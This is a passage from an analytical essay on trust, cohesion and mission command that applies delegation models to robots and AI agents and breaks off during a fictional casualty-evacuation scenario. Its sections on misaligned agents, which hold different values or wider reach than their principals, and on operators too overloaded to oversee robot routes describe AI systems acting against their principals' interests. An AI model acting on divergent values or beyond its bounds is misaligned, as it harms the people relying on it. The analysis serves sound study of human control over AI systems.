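The largest body of evidence on trust in teams comes mostly from outside the armed forces. *Trust and team performance* (De Jong, Dirks and Gillespie, 2016) combined 112 studies of 7,763 teams and estimated a correlation of 0.30 between how much team members trusted one another and how well the team performed. That corresponds to about 9 per cent of the variation in performance between teams. The paper described the effect as above average, presumably compared with other things that psychologists correlate with performance.

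A simple correlation between trust and team performance could be misleading. Members of a team that has done well may trust each other because of that success, while the team keeps doing well for other reasons, such as talent. A good leader might also produce both trust and performance. De Jong and colleagues therefore controlled for past performance and for the team's trust in its leader, and the relationship held. It also held for both trust based on judging colleagues competent and reliable and trust based on emotional bonds. These controls rule out the most obvious alternative explanations, but others remain. Better equipment, for example, might improve a team's performance and also give its members less to quarrel about.

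*Team trust and team performance*, Morrissette's thesis on real educational and organizational teams, found a similar average correlation of 0.34 between trust and performance across 84 studies, or 0.40 after correcting for unreliable measurement. The studies' results varied by more than chance would explain, so the average may not apply to a particular commander's battalion.

De Jong and colleagues found that the relationship depended on how much members relied on each other's work, how unequally the team distributed authority, and how much members' skills differed. According to ScienceForWork's *Trust*, a summary of the research for managers, trust seemed to matter most in teams where a few people made the decisions and least where members could work fairly independently.

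Several hundred people will drive to wherever the lieutenant sends them, and most of them have no say in where that is, so they need to trust her a good deal. She is therefore not independent in the relevant sense, and this finding conflicts less than it first seems to with the claim by mission command's supporters that trust matters more as a commander hands over more decisions. The meta-analysis also measured trust among team members, and included trust in the leader only as a control. It did not measure the leader's trust in the members, which determines how much freedom a subordinate gets, or separate performance in following a plan from performance in departing from one.

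### Do soldiers have to like each other?

Trust is one of several things that hold a team together. Researchers have argued for decades about whether armies should care more about social cohesion (friendship) or task cohesion (commitment to the job).

The emphasis on personal bonds goes back to the sociologists Edward Shils and Morris Janowitz, who argued in 1948 that German soldiers in the Second World War kept fighting mainly out of loyalty to the small group around them, and much less because of Nazi ideology. In *Why They Fight* (2003), Leonard Wong and his colleagues similarly concluded that American soldiers fought for each other, after interviewing US troops fresh from battle in Iraq and, for comparison, captured soldiers of the Iraqi regular army. The view is still common among officers. *Becoming Not Joining*, an article from Marine Corps University, concludes that a soldier's bond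 with the person fighting beside them compels action in battle more reliably than political rhetoric or abstract allegiance.

Robert MacCoun, Elizabeth Kier and Aaron Belkin disagreed with Wong. According to the Palm Center's (2006) summary of their case, a large body of research links task cohesion with performance, and experience from military desegregation, foreign armed forces, and police and fire departments supports the same conclusion. MacCoun had argued ten years earlier that performance depends on task cohesion rather than social cohesion, since people can work well together without being friends.

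The argument mattered outside psychology because the United States then barred openly gay people from military service, and supporters of the ban said it protected unit cohesion. That defence failed if only social cohesion was at risk and social cohesion did not affect performance. Belkin directed the think tank, which studied sexual minorities in the military. Both sides had a policy in mind when they chose which findings to stress, though Belkin's interest doesn't make the argument wrong.

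Wong's team replied that their critics had misunderstood the study, which asked why soldiers stay in battle despite the danger and made no claim about how well they fight. This is a fair reply, because a soldier can be unwilling to abandon his friends and still fight badly. But a study of motivation alone cannot show that friendship makes a unit more effective. Interviews are also a weak way to study motivation, since a soldier who has just come out of a battle may say he fought for his friends because soldiers respect that answer.

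For his 2013 book *The Combat Soldier*, the British sociologist Anthony King studied British, French, German, Canadian and American infantry who had fought in Iraq or Afghanistan. King (2021) later attributed their performance mainly to training and drills in *Broadening the Perspective on Military Cohesion*. Mass armies of conscripts often lacked such training and made up for it with appeals to patriotism, ethnicity and masculine honour. In professional armies, soldiers are comrades because of their shared expertise, which King thinks is why units have been able to integrate women, ethnic minorities and gay soldiers, though not without conflict.

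King uses "cohesion" to mean combat performance, so his definition can't be used to test whether cohesion improves performance. His explanation also fits some kinds of fighting better than others. Drills can explain how a squad clears a building in a well-practised sequence, but they are less help to a lieutenant whose bridge has collapsed, because she needs initiative once the drill no longer applies. Even so, if her platoon can scout a river and mark a route without detailed instructions, she has more time to think about where the battalion should cross.

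The statistics link performance more closely to task cohesion than to social cohesion, though the difference is smaller than MacCoun's side of the dispute suggests. Two of the main sources are *A quantitative integration of the military cohesion literature* (Oliver and colleagues, 1999), which drew on 39 military samples, and *Cohesion and performance in groups* (Beal, Cohen and colleagues, 2003), which combined studies of many kinds of groups.

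| What the researchers compared with cohesion | Source | Correlation |
|---|---|---|
| Performance of the military group | Oliver and colleagues | 0.40 |
| Performance of the individual soldier | Oliver and colleagues | 0.20 |
| Readiness | Oliver and colleagues | 0.30 |
| Indiscipline | Oliver and colleagues | −0.14 |
| What group members do | Beal and colleagues | about 0.30 |
| Results that the group achieves | Beal and colleagues | about 0.17 |

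The military figure for group performance is fairly high, but Oliver and colleagues cautioned that the figures for readiness and indiscipline came from few samples. The gap between the two figures from Beal and colleagues is what one would expect if cohesion affects people's actions more than their luck. Whether initiative matches intent depends on people's actions, so the higher figure is probably more relevant here.

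Beal and colleagues also found that liking, commitment to the task and pride in the group each had their own relationship with performance. A later meta-analysis, *The team cohesion-performance relationship*, combined 195 results from 12,023 teams or participants and found a stronger relationship for task cohesion than for social cohesion. In some settings, however, measures less tied to the team's work, such as social cohesion, predicted performance just as well. MacCoun, Kier and Belkin were therefore probably right that task cohesion matters more, but the claim that liking makes no difference looks too strong.

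The advantage of task cohesion may come partly from how researchers measure it. Asking members whether their team works hard together towards its goals is similar to asking whether it performs well, so people who answer both questions are likely to give matching answers. Asking whether they enjoy one another's company is less similar, so their answers would correlate less with performance even if friendship were just as useful.

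### Does cohesion cause success?

Success can also produce cohesion. A platoon that comes through a difficult operation well may become close because of it, and a survey taken afterwards would show that cohesive platoons perform better. This effect could in principle account for the entire 0.40 correlation in the military studies.

Part of the link between cohesion and performance probably arises because performing well makes a team more cohesive. *Longitudinal studies on cohesion in a military context* (2022), a review of 35 studies, describes one deployment in which soldiers' ratings of their unit's ability to do its mission predicted cohesion before, during and late in the tour. Laboratory evidence also supports this view. *The Relation Between Group Cohesiveness and Performance* (Mullen and Copper, 1995) found a small relationship overall, which was weaker where experimenters had created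 the cohesion than where it already existed.

*Modeling reciprocal team cohesion-performance relationships* (2015), the most direct attempt to separate cause from effect, followed 205 students in 57 teams through a ten-week business simulation. The researchers measured cohesion and performance repeatedly to test whether each predicted the other later. The paper reports effects in both directions, but cohesion affected later performance more strongly than performance affected later cohesion, and the effect of cohesion grew over the ten weeks. A second group of students mostly showed the same pattern, and 17 earlier studies of similar design also pointed to effects in both directions.

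Cohesion probably does improve performance, though a single survey exaggerates the effect. The students were running imaginary companies, however, not fighting in combat. Their academic ability was related to performance but not to cohesion, so a commander could be wrong to assume that a close-knit platoon is capable.

The military review found four studies of deliberate attempts to build cohesion, which lasted from a few hours to a few months. Only one, which measured cohesion before and after a ropes course, found a clear change, and none followed its soldiers for long. Keeping soldiers together seems more promising. In one comparison, soldiers who joined as whole units rated their bonds with peers and leaders higher after six months than soldiers who joined as individual replacements. Six months later, only the difference in bonds with peers remained.

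### Trust among strangers

During the Al-Aqsa Intifada, the conflict with the Palestinians that began in 2000, Israeli commanders often assembled combat units for short operations from whatever elements were available. Soldiers from different branches, with no common background and little time to get to know each other, worked together briefly and then separated. Ben-Shalom, Lehrer and Ben-Ari (2005), in *Cohesion during military operations*, observed these "instant units" and judged that their fighting power had not suffered.

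They proposed several explanations and gave particular weight to swift trust, which people extend to strangers because of their roles. An infantry captain who has never met a tank commander still knows roughly what the army trains tank commanders to do, and can begin by assuming that this one can do it. This trust comes from the institution they share and helps to explain how strangers could work together, although serving in the same armed forces and going through the same training system had given them some shared history.

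The researchers based the finding on observing units in action. They did not compare these units with a matched set of long-established units given the same operations, which might have done better still. The Israeli forces also had far more firepower than their opponents, so some units could have worked together rather badly and still won.

Swift trust has poor resolution because it depends on the category a person belongs to. The infantry captain's expectations may be right about tank commanders on average, but he can't tell from them whether this one is reckless. Trust in a new leader can also change as people get to know him. Dirks, Sweeney and their colleagues (2021) pointed out that some leaders start with high trust and lose part of it over their first months. This matters because soldiers may trust two leaders equally on a given day even though their trust in one is rising and their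 trust in the other is falling.

It may also be easier to trust a stranger's skill than to trust him to forgive a mistake. The tank commander can assume that an infantry captain knows how to assault a building, because the army tests for that. He has much less evidence that the captain will defend him if he leaves his assigned position and turns out to be wrong. If so, improvised units could be good at carrying out a plan but hesitant to depart from it. The Israeli study's evidence about fighting power doesn't settle this, because a unit can fight well with or without that hesitation.

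### Loyalty to the group against the commander

Cohesion can help a group resist its commander as well as serve him. Suppose the lieutenant's platoon is exhausted, and her sergeants agree that nobody should have to wade into a cold river at two in the morning, so they report that the ford is too deep. The crossing would not happen, and if the battalion commander asked, all thirty soldiers would confirm the false report, because contradicting the sergeants would mean betraying friends.

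MacCoun warned in 1996 that very high social cohesion can lead to poor group decisions, insubordination and even mutiny. The anthropologist Donna Winslow concluded that intense loyalty within a group can undermine discipline and defeat the organization's purposes. A lieutenant whose soldiers value loyalty highly may also find it hard to ask them to take a risk that the commander's intent requires.

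Cohesive units had slightly less indiscipline (a correlation of −0.14), which seems to point the other way. But an army can usually count only reported offences, and members of a close group may be reluctant to report one another. The lower count could plausibly reflect either better discipline or more concealment, and we can't tell which from a weak average correlation based on a handful of samples.

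A commander would benefit from knowing whether soldiers are attached to him as well as to each other. Researchers call bonds between peers horizontal cohesion and bonds with leaders vertical cohesion. All 18 studies of the effects of cohesion in the 2022 military review measured horizontal cohesion, and only three examined vertical cohesion separately. Sixteen of the 18 dealt with effects on individuals, most often on mental health. A close platoon may well protect its members from some of the psychological harm of war, as several of those studies found, but a commander needs a different measurement to tell whether it will act on his intent.

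In Murphy's Australian exercise, three subordinates agreed with each other but not with their commander, which was a mild version of the problem. A cohesive group would be more confident in such a shared mistake and slower to correct it. Improvised units may have an advantage here. An engineer on loan from another company has fewer friendships to protect and is more likely to point out that a ford is shallower than the group thinks.

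### Praising initiative and punishing it

General Mark Milley, then the US Army's chief of staff, said of the Army's own doctrine, "We preach Mission Command, but we don't necessarily practice it." Voss (2019) reported his remarks for the Army's training command in *TRADOC CG emphasizes the importance of Mission Command*. General Stephen Townsend, who led that command, said that many in the Army found the doctrine confusing or insincere. Senior leaders also complained that years of mandatory training had taken away junior leaders' opportunities to lead.

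Admissions like these carry some weight because an army seldom gains by making them. But Townsend was also introducing a new edition of the doctrine, which gave him a reason to emphasize the problem it was meant to fix. "Many" also gives no specific number. The remarks show that the generals responsible for mission command thought the problem serious, but not how often a lieutenant in an ordinary battalion encounters it.

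Confusion and insincerity also need different remedies. In a 2020 monograph at the U.S. Army's staff college, Major Ryan Alexander blamed confusion on frequent changes to the doctrine, counting five rewrites of one field manual since 2003 and four of the publication on mission command. Clearer writing and better teaching might fix that confusion, but a captain who understands the doctrine and has watched his colonel relieve someone for following it will reasonably conclude that commanders don't mean what it says.

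Close supervision has become easier as communications have improved. Daniels described how superiors usually come to intervene. A superior sees a subordinate doing something differently than he would, assumes the subordinate doesn't know how, and decides to straighten things out. Daniels wants the superior to ask first whether his order was clear and whether he explained its limits, and to step in only if he did both and something still needs correcting. If headquarters learns something vital, Daniels says it should pass the information on and, if necessary, order a change. This exception matters because headquarters may be the only place that knows artillery is about to hit the next bridge. Daniels is giving an officer's opinion, though, and has no data on how often intervention makes things worse.

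Milley wanted officers to practise mission command every day, even in administrative tasks. This makes sense if people learn mostly from minor matters what their commander will tolerate. A captain who needs permission to change a training schedule, for example, is unlikely to believe he can change a plan of attack on his own.

One tolerant commander may not be enough to encourage initiative, because he has to answer to his own superiors for a lieutenant's mistakes. Suppose a lieutenant's captain, battalion commander and brigade commander would each defend an honest mistake four times out of five. If their decisions were independent, all three would defend her only about half the time. Superiors also notice the mistakes of people who act more easily than the opportunities lost by people who wait. They investigate when a lieutenant gets trucks stuck in a river, but rarely when she fails to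 look for a ford.

Sharpe and Creviston recalled that General Martin Dempsey, as chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, wanted the forces to challenge leaders "to the point of failure" to evaluate their character. Failing in training is a good way to learn what one can do, but an officer who knows that superiors are evaluating him has a reason to avoid failure. An army could measure how much this matters by giving officers the situations that Shattuck gave his company commanders, telling half that their answers would go into their personnel files and the other half that nobody outside the room would see them. If the first group held to the original plan more often, the difference would show how much the fear of blame reduced initiative.

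## When is it right to delegate, and how much?

A commander would still have to decide which choices to leave to his subordinates even if none of them feared blame. The U.S. Army wants the benefit of initiative to outweigh its risk, and simple algebra shows how good a subordinate's judgement must be for that to happen.

### A threshold for delegating

Before the column sets out, the battalion commander can decide whether the lieutenant may choose another crossing if the bridge turns out to be gone. Let p be the chance that her decision serves his intent, G the gain if it does, and L the loss if it does not. V is the value of the alternative, in which she reports what she has found and waits for orders. Delegating is worth pG − (1 − p)L on average, so he should delegate when

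pG − (1 − p)L > V, which is the same as p > (V + L)/(G + L).

Suppose a good crossing is worth 10, a bad one is worth -30 because trucks get stuck under artillery fire, and waiting is worth 2. The threshold is then 32/40, or 0.8. A lieutenant who is right three times out of four isn't good enough, because each mistake loses three times what a success gains.

V depends largely on the radio. If it works and the commander can give a sound answer in ten minutes, waiting might be worth 6, and the threshold rises to 0.9. If it is dead and waiting means missing the dawn, V might be −6, and the threshold falls to 0.6. The threshold falls because waiting has become a worse option, not because the lieutenant's judgement has improved.

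The lieutenant who feared a reprimand was in effect using the same formula, but she set V to zero and counted her own penalties instead of the battalion's losses.

The commander can also tighten the bounds on the subordinate's authority, for example by telling her to send one truck across before the rest. If that cuts L from 30 to 10 and leaves G unchanged, the threshold falls from 0.8 to 0.6. Usually, though, tighter bounds also reduce G. If the slower crossing lowers G to 6, the threshold is 0.75. If G falls to 5, the threshold is back at 0.8, and any further reduction in G makes delegation harder to justify than it was without the tighter bounds.

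Tight bounds can therefore suit a doubtful subordinate and waste a good one:

| Chance of serving the intent (p) | Loose bounds (G = 10, L = 30) | Tight bounds (G = 6, L = 10) | Waiting for orders |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.70 | −2.0 | 1.2 | 2.0 |
| 0.80 | 2.0 | 2.8 | 2.0 |
| 0.95 | 8.0 | 5.2 | 2.0 |

With these numbers, the commander should make her wait if p is below 0.75, delegate within tight bounds up to about 0.83, and loosen the bounds above that.

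No commander knows these numbers exactly, and p is the hardest to estimate, for both people and machines. Machine testers have their own methods for estimating it. The battalion commanders in Shattuck and Woods's simulation accepted 53 per cent of their subordinates' responses, which is below even the 0.6 threshold for p. But that figure may be too low, and a commander who is out of contact may have little to gain by making people wait. With G and L both at 10, delegating to someone who is right 53 per cent of the time is worthwhile whenever V is below 0.6.

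### A biased subordinate who knows the river

The threshold rule treats a decision as either right or wrong, but many decisions vary in how good they are. Economists often model these decisions with a superior who lacks local information and a subordinate who has it but wants a slightly different outcome.

Suppose the best crossing for the battalion is equally likely to be anywhere along one kilometre of river. The lieutenant's scouts can find the exact spot, but she prefers to cross 100 metres downstream of it, where trees would give her platoon cover. The commander's loss is the square of the distance between the chosen crossing and the best one, so one large miss is worse than several small ones that add up to the same distance.

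If he delegates, she always crosses 100 metres too far downstream, and his loss is her bias squared, or 10,000. If he decides from the map, his best choice is the middle of the stretch, and his average loss is the variance of the best location, about 83,000. He should prefer delegating to deciding alone as long as her squared bias is less than the variance of the best location. If her scouts make mistakes, he has to add the variance of their errors to her squared bias.

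He could also ask for a report and then decide for himself. This would be ideal if she told him the exact spot. But if he takes her reports at face value, she can get the crossing she wants by naming a place 100 metres downstream of the best one. If he corrects for that, she can exaggerate more. Dessein (2002), in *Authority and Communication in Organizations*, found that the superior does better to delegate than to ask, as long as the conflict of interest is not too large relative to the superior's uncertainty.

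The model in *Relational Delegation* (Alonso and Matouschek, 2004) shows how much information the report loses. With a bias of 100 metres, she can credibly tell him only whether the best site is in the first 300 metres or the remaining 700. He then picks the middle of that part, at 150 or 650 metres. If the best site is exactly at 300, she would like to cross at 400, which is equally far from both of his choices, so she has nothing to gain by lying. If the best site is on either side of that point, telling the truth gets her the choice she prefers.

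| Arrangement | Average squared loss | Typical miss (its square root) |
|---|---|---|
| The commander decides from the map | 83,000 | 289 m |
| The lieutenant reports and he decides | 31,000 | 176 m |
| The lieutenant decides | 10,000 | 100 m |
| The lieutenant decides, but not beyond 900 m | 8,700 | 93 m |

The last row uses a result of the economist Bengt Holmström, which *Optimal Delegation with a Finite Number of States* (Anesi and Seidmann, 2009) describes and extends. Since the lieutenant always errs downstream, the commander should forbid only the far downstream end. The limit makes little difference here, but if her bias were 200 metres, the best limit would be at 800 metres and the typical miss would fall from 200 metres to 171. The best limit tightens as her bias grows, until she has nothing left to decide.

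Anesi and Seidmann found that when only a few conditions are possible, the superior must also exclude some intermediate options. They compare this to a judge who tells jurors not to convict on a lesser charge as a compromise. A commander might likewise rule out a half-measure, such as sending only the light vehicles across, if he thinks a nervous lieutenant would choose it too often.

Dessein's comparison depends on the subordinate slanting her report. Armies train officers to report truthfully, and if this lieutenant does so, the commander can choose the exact site himself. His only reasons to delegate would then be the dead radio or the lack of time. He also has less reason to distrust a robot that sends unprocessed depth readings than one that sends only a recommendation.

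Dessein's result can also fail when only the subordinate knows whether interests conflict, according to *Leveraging private information when interests diverge* (Dominguez-Martinez and Sloof, 2026). In its laboratory game, a manager and a worker want the same project in three situations and opposite ones in a fourth, and only the worker knows which situation they are in. Workers nearly always told the truth when interests agreed and distorted it when they clashed, so asking the worker was more useful than the simplest theory predicted. In theory, given the game's payoffs, a manager who delegates should allow all three projects if the chance of agreement is above 0.7, exclude the worst if it is between about 0.52 and 0.7, and leave the worker no choice below that.

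The condition is simpler for a yes-or-no decision, such as whether to cross at this ford tonight. *Persuasion, Delegation, and Private Information in Algorithm-Assisted Decisions* (Xu, 2024) studies a superior and a better-informed agent who both see an algorithm's prediction. It finds that the superior should delegate if and only if she would make the same decision as the agent, given the agent's information. This is close to match to intent, except that the superior has to judge it beforehand.

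### Who really decides

A commander can keep the right to decide and still have little control. *Formal and Real Authority in Organizations* (Aghion and Tirole, 1997) distinguishes formal authority, which is the right to decide, from real authority, which is effective control over the decision. If the battalion commander insists on approving every crossing but knows nothing about the river, he will approve whatever the lieutenant proposes, because a site he picked himself would probably be worse. The lieutenant then has real authority over the crossing, even though formal authority stays with him.

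In their model, both people have to work to find out which options are good. The more often the superior learns enough to overrule the subordinate, the less she gains from investigating. Suppose the subordinate values her own choice at 10 and her superior's at 6 on average, and he has an even chance of learning enough to choose for himself. If he keeps formal authority, finding a good option is worth 5 to her, because half the time he will overrule her. If he gives up the right to overrule her, it is worth 7, the 10 from her own choice minus the 3 she could expect from relying on his. She then has more reason to investigate thoroughly, but he loses the chance to correct her when he knows better.

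Aghion and Tirole found that a superior who is already very well informed should keep the decision, since the subordinate's extra effort then adds little. They also found that a subordinate who fears being overruled may withhold information. If the lieutenant and her commander want sufficiently different things, she may not tell him which stretches her scouts have searched, because he could use this to find a site he prefers to hers.

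Overload and urgency shift real authority to subordinates even when the formal rules stay the same. A superior with many subordinates has less time to investigate each proposal, and one with a short deadline may approve a proposal without checking it. Aghion and Tirole argued that organizations do best when superiors have somewhat too much to supervise, because a busy superior can credibly promise not to interfere.

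The part of this theory about effort hardly applies to a robot, which won't scout less thoroughly when it is likely to be overruled, but the part about overload applies fully to the person supervising it. An operator who has only a few seconds to approve each route for twenty robots has formal authority over all of them and real authority over very few. Requiring human approval gives a human control only if they have time to find out what they are approving.

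### Trusting an agent with one problem or with any problem

In the cases so far, the commander knew roughly what he was delegating. Telling a subordinate to handle whatever comes up takes much more trust. *A Decision-Theoretic Approach for Managing Misalignment* (Herrmann, Qian and colleagues, 2025) analyses this difference for AI systems in terms of how accurate the agent's beliefs are, how closely its values align with those of the person delegating, and what actions are available to it (its reach).

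In one of their examples, Alice can delegate a choice to Bob, who is better informed but has different values. The choice is whether to open a box that contains −5, 3 or 8 with equal probability, or leave it shut and get nothing. On her own, Alice always opens it and averages 2. Bob can first rule out one of the values that is not in the box. If he shared her values, her average would rise to 2.33. But opening the box is worth either 4 more or 3 less to him than to her, so he sometimes opens it when leaving it shut would be better for her, and sometimes leaves it shut when she would be better off opening it. Her average if she delegates is therefore 1.92, slightly less than she gets on her own.

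Greater reach can make up for a difference in values. In another example, Alice and Bob have identical beliefs and values, but Alice has access to three boxes and Bob to the same three plus two good ones. The average payoff rises from 0.67 to 1.9 when Bob chooses, so Alice would still gain if he kept 1 of that for himself. Greater reach can also let an agent do more harm. The robot that can drive to the intact bridge five kilometres away has more options than a lieutenant on foot, and one of them is to lead the battalion into its own side's artillery fire. Bounds of authority reduce this danger by limiting the agent's reach, without changing its beliefs or values.

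The framework's scoring method needs some care because it credits a decision-maker with the losses avoided. In one example, it favours paying a cautious adviser a fixed fee of $50, even though Alice would lose about $27 on average by hiring him and nothing by leaving every box shut. The fee makes the boxes worse for her, which makes the losses he avoids look larger. A commander would do better to compare expected payoffs directly.

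The paper's main result is a condition for trusting an agent with any problem at all. If the two share the same values, Alice must have what Kevin Dorst and his colleagues call total trust, which means that whenever she learns the agent expects some quantity to be at least a certain amount, she comes to expect at least that amount too. If their values may differ, the condition is even harder to meet. Once Alice knew what the agent believed and wanted, she would have to agree with it about which of any two actions was better. A single disagreement breaks the condition, because "any problem" includes a choice between just those two actions, which she would rather make herself.

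A principal can delegate a specified problem without agreeing with the agent so completely. Herrmann and colleagues describe a principal who thinks rain has a 50 per cent chance, and an agent whose forecast will be either 60 or 40 per cent. She thinks the agent is much too cautious, because she believes it always rains after the higher forecast and never after the lower one. Suppose the only decision is whether to buy a ticket that pays 1 if it rains. Whatever the ticket's price, she expects to lose nothing by letting the agent decide instead of deciding without its forecast. At a price of 0.5, she expects the agent to buy only when it will rain. At 0.9 the agent never buys, but without its forecast she wouldn't either. She would disagree with the agent at that price only if she heard the higher forecast, because she would then want the ticket.

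Suppose a commander using the original threshold rule has a robot that is right about 95 per cent of roads and 50 per cent of river crossings, with two road decisions for every crossing. Its average is 80 per cent, exactly the threshold, so delegating everything is worth 2 per decision, the same as waiting. If he delegates only the roads and waits at the crossings, the average value rises to 6. The extra 4 comes entirely from better resolution, since the robot is no better than before.

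These results assume that both parties hold consistent beliefs and choose whatever they expect to be best. Herrmann and colleagues expect real AI systems, whose aims may be inconsistent or hard to see, to make broad delegation even harder. Fatigue in human subordinates may well have the same effect.

### Should control vary with the situation?

The threshold depends on the stakes, the communications and the subordinate, so one level of control is unlikely to suit every operation. In *The Trouble with Mission Command*, Hill and Niemi (2017) argued on similar grounds against the U.S. Army's standing preference for decentralization, and complained that its doctrine gives officers no tools for working out where control should lie. Hill was a professor at the Army War College and Niemi was an Army colonel.

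They distinguish between knowing what is happening and understanding why it is happening and what to do about it. Sensors and radios give more and more people the facts, but good judgement remains rare. They would therefore give each decision to whoever understands the situation best and can still decide in time, whether that is a battalion commander at the front or a staff officer far away.

They proposed four questions for finding that person: how the decision cycle works, how complex the problems are, how difficult communication is, and what failure would mean politically and strategically. Most of these correspond to terms in the threshold rule. Fast decisions and poor communications lower V, the value of waiting, while strategic danger raises L. Complexity can favor delegation or weigh against it. The crew of Apollo 13 needed engineers on the ground to help them make an air filter, but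 a lieutenant beside a river may see a great deal that she can't describe over the radio.

Hill and Niemi also pointed out that ancient Macedonian phalanxes depended on soldiers keeping formation, and that General Custer was exercising mission command when he led his men to disaster at the Little Bighorn. Anyone can find such examples for either side, and they claimed only that both centralized and decentralized control have worked. They also predicted that autonomous weapons would push control up the chain of command, because an officer near the fighting could not intervene usefully in a system acting at machine speed. That is plausible, but an officer at headquarters could not keep up either. Commanders at any level would have to control such machines mostly by setting limits beforehand.

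The two sides disagree less than the article's title suggests, and mainly about what a commander should do when he isn't sure. Hill and Niemi themselves quoted a 1996 Marine Corps manual that tells commanders to mix detailed and mission methods according to the task, the enemy and the quality of their people. The Army's current manual also lets subordinates decide only as much as the situation allows.

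Supporters of a standing preference can reply that authority is of little use to a subordinate who can't predict whether she will have it. If the commander decides afresh each time, the lieutenant at the river has to guess what he would have decided tonight. Aghion and Tirole's theory supports this reply. Each decision to overrule a subordinate on a minor matter may be right on its own, but subordinates who expect to be overruled stop looking for better options. A superior who deals with many subordinates over the years can therefore gain from a reputation for intervening only when it matters. Alonso and Matouschek similarly found that a patient superior can sustain a rule of accepting proposals up to a known limit, even though he could break it at any time.

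A standing preference for delegation also restrains superiors who like being in charge. In *Organizations with Power-Hungry Agents*, Dessein and Holden (2021) modelled people who get a private benefit from making decisions, and found that uninformed superiors may then fail to delegate. Such a commander could easily convince himself that the situation called for closer control.

Authority can vary with the situation and still be predictable. The commander might tell the lieutenant, "If the radio works, call me. If it doesn't, choose any crossing inside our own area." His control then depends on the situation, much as Hill and Niemi wanted, but she always knows what she may decide. He can't write such a rule for unforeseen events, so he also needs a default. Favoring initiative is sensible when communications are likely to fail, provided the limits on her authority rule out the worst mistakes.

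### Learning, morale, coordination and blame

The threshold rule treats p as fixed, but a commander can learn about it by delegating. Suppose he thinks a new lieutenant is equally likely to be right 90 per cent or 50 per cent of the time. That averages 70 per cent, below the original threshold of 0.8, so he never delegates and never finds out. One trial would leave him 4 worse off on average than waiting. If it showed for certain which kind she was, and five similar decisions lay ahead, the knowledge would gain him 10 on average. A single trial never reveals that much, but several low-stakes trials in exercises might come close. Herrmann and colleagues treat repeated delegation as a learning problem of this kind, and warn that trial and error becomes less suitable as the stakes rise.

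Morale is missing too. Hill and Niemi dismissed the argument that delegation keeps officers happy, on the grounds that defeat and death hurt morale more than micromanagement does. That addresses officers' comfort but not their later behaviour. If close control this year teaches captains to wait for instructions, p will be lower next year, and the commander's decision to keep control will seem right.

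Most of these models have only one subordinate, but *When Does Coordination Require Centralization?*, by Alonso, Dessein and Matouschek, studies organizations whose divisions must suit their decisions both to local conditions and to one another. If three lieutenants in a battalion each have an independent 90 per cent chance of choosing well, and the plan works only if all three do, its chance of success is about 73 per cent. Choices that are sensible alone may also clash, for instance if two lieutenants send their trucks down the same narrow road.

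The rule also assumes that the commander counts the whole loss. Dominguez-Martinez and Sloof note that some experimenters have studied delegation as a way of shifting responsibility. A commander who expects a lieutenant to take half the blame for a failed crossing may act as though L were 15 instead of 30. His threshold would fall from 0.8 to 0.68, and he would delegate decisions that the army would want him to keep. A robot can't share the blame, so he ought to be more careful when delegating to one, unless he expects to pass the blame to the manufacturer.

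## Which parts of mission command can apply to machines?

A commander who practises mission command needs subordinates who are likely to be right and who also understand his purpose, act on it without new orders and trust him to stand by them. In *Mission Command and Armed Robotic Systems Command and Control* (2020), Robert Bunker, a security analyst who taught at the US Army War College, considered how far machines could do the same.

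Bunker held that mission command is solely a way for humans to command humans. Machines decide by algorithm, whereas human thinking also involves emotion and a search for what is right, and he noted that machines have no sense of camaraderie, honour or self-sacrifice. According to AUSA, the association that published his paper, he called for a full review of how AI would operate under the doctrine. But he did not rule machines out entirely. *Meaningful Human Command* (Hepworth, Assaad and colleagues, 2026) lists his verdict on each principle and revises four of those verdicts in the machine's favour.

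| Can a machine meet this principle? | Bunker | Hepworth and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Competence | Yes | Not reassessed |
| Risk acceptance | Yes | Yes |
| Disciplined initiative | Partly | Yes, within functional bounds |
| Mission orders | Partly | Yes |
| Commander's intent | Partly | Yes |
| Shared understanding | Partly | Yes, as "functional confidence" |
| Mutual trust | No | No |

### The principles one by one

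Few people would dispute that a robot can be competent, but a commander still has to ask which tasks it does well.

Both assessments also conclude that machines can accept risk, because software can estimate the odds of a breakdown or an ambush and compare routes accordingly. That conclusion is fair for estimating risk, but the commander still has to accept it. When the battalion commander sends trucks across a doubtful ford, he decides that the crossing is worth some chance of losing them. A robot can apply a trade-off between speed and safety that someone has given it, but it has nothing to lose if the trucks sink.

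Hepworth and colleagues take their definitions from Australian doctrine, which makes both risk acceptance and initiative depend on trust between commanders and subordinates. It therefore seems odd that a machine could be capable of risk acceptance and initiative but not of trust. The likely explanation is that people need this trust because they fear blame, while a machine can act without it because it has no such fear.

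Shared understanding means that commander and subordinate have a common picture of the problem, the surroundings, the purpose and the risks. Bunker was unsure whether a machine could share an understanding of ethical matters as well as technical ones. Hepworth and colleagues changed the rating from "partly" to "yes" on a weak basis. They argue that a machine needs only a working model of the mission, its objectives and its limits, but they also report that researchers have measured shared understanding only from the human side, mostly with questionnaires, and have not defined what it would mean for the machine to understand.

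A planning program can act on the explicit part of a commander's intent, treating the stated purpose as a goal and the stated limits as constraints, if someone puts them in a form it can process. Hepworth and colleagues suggest Onto4MAT, a formal vocabulary that people and software agents can both use to represent roles, constraints and the reasons for decisions. They also mention JSwarm, a language for directing groups of robots, which borrows its structure from Jingulu, an Aboriginal Australian language. These tools can represent what a commander has made explicit, but they don't solve the problem Pigeau and McCann raised, that a commander can never finish listing what he would not want. Software that has learned from many human decisions might learn some of those unstated limits, but the commander would have to find out which ones.

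Mission orders raise the same difficulty in practice. "Deliver these crates to the ford by four" is easy to translate into a goal, but "Hold the crossing" implies dozens of tasks that the order does not name, such as keeping the road clear for ambulances.

For disciplined initiative, Hepworth and colleagues claim only that a machine can solve local problems within set limits. They accept that as the surroundings become more complex, a machine is more likely to misread the intent or overstep its bounds. They illustrate the idea with a fictional story about evacuating a casualty.

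### A wounded soldier and a fallen tree

An exploding drone hits an armoured vehicle and leaves a soldier unconscious and in urgent need of surgery. Headquarters refuses to send aircraft because of enemy air defences. To avoid taking more soldiers out of the battle, the unit's commander verbally orders an uncrewed ground vehicle to get the soldier to surgical care and tells it the priorities and limits.

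The vehicle's console displays three routes. The fastest crosses open ground, where the enemy could easily see the vehicle. The second runs under trees, with a moderate risk of detection and some chance of obstacles. The third has the lowest risk of detection but is steep and slow, and might exhaust the battery. The commander compares the estimates, chooses the route under the trees, and orders the vehicle to put concealment ahead of speed. The vehicle must report at once if its exposure rises above normal limits. It must also notify the commander, with a recommendation, if leaving the route would add more than 5 per cent to the journey time. The vehicle repeats the main points to the commander.

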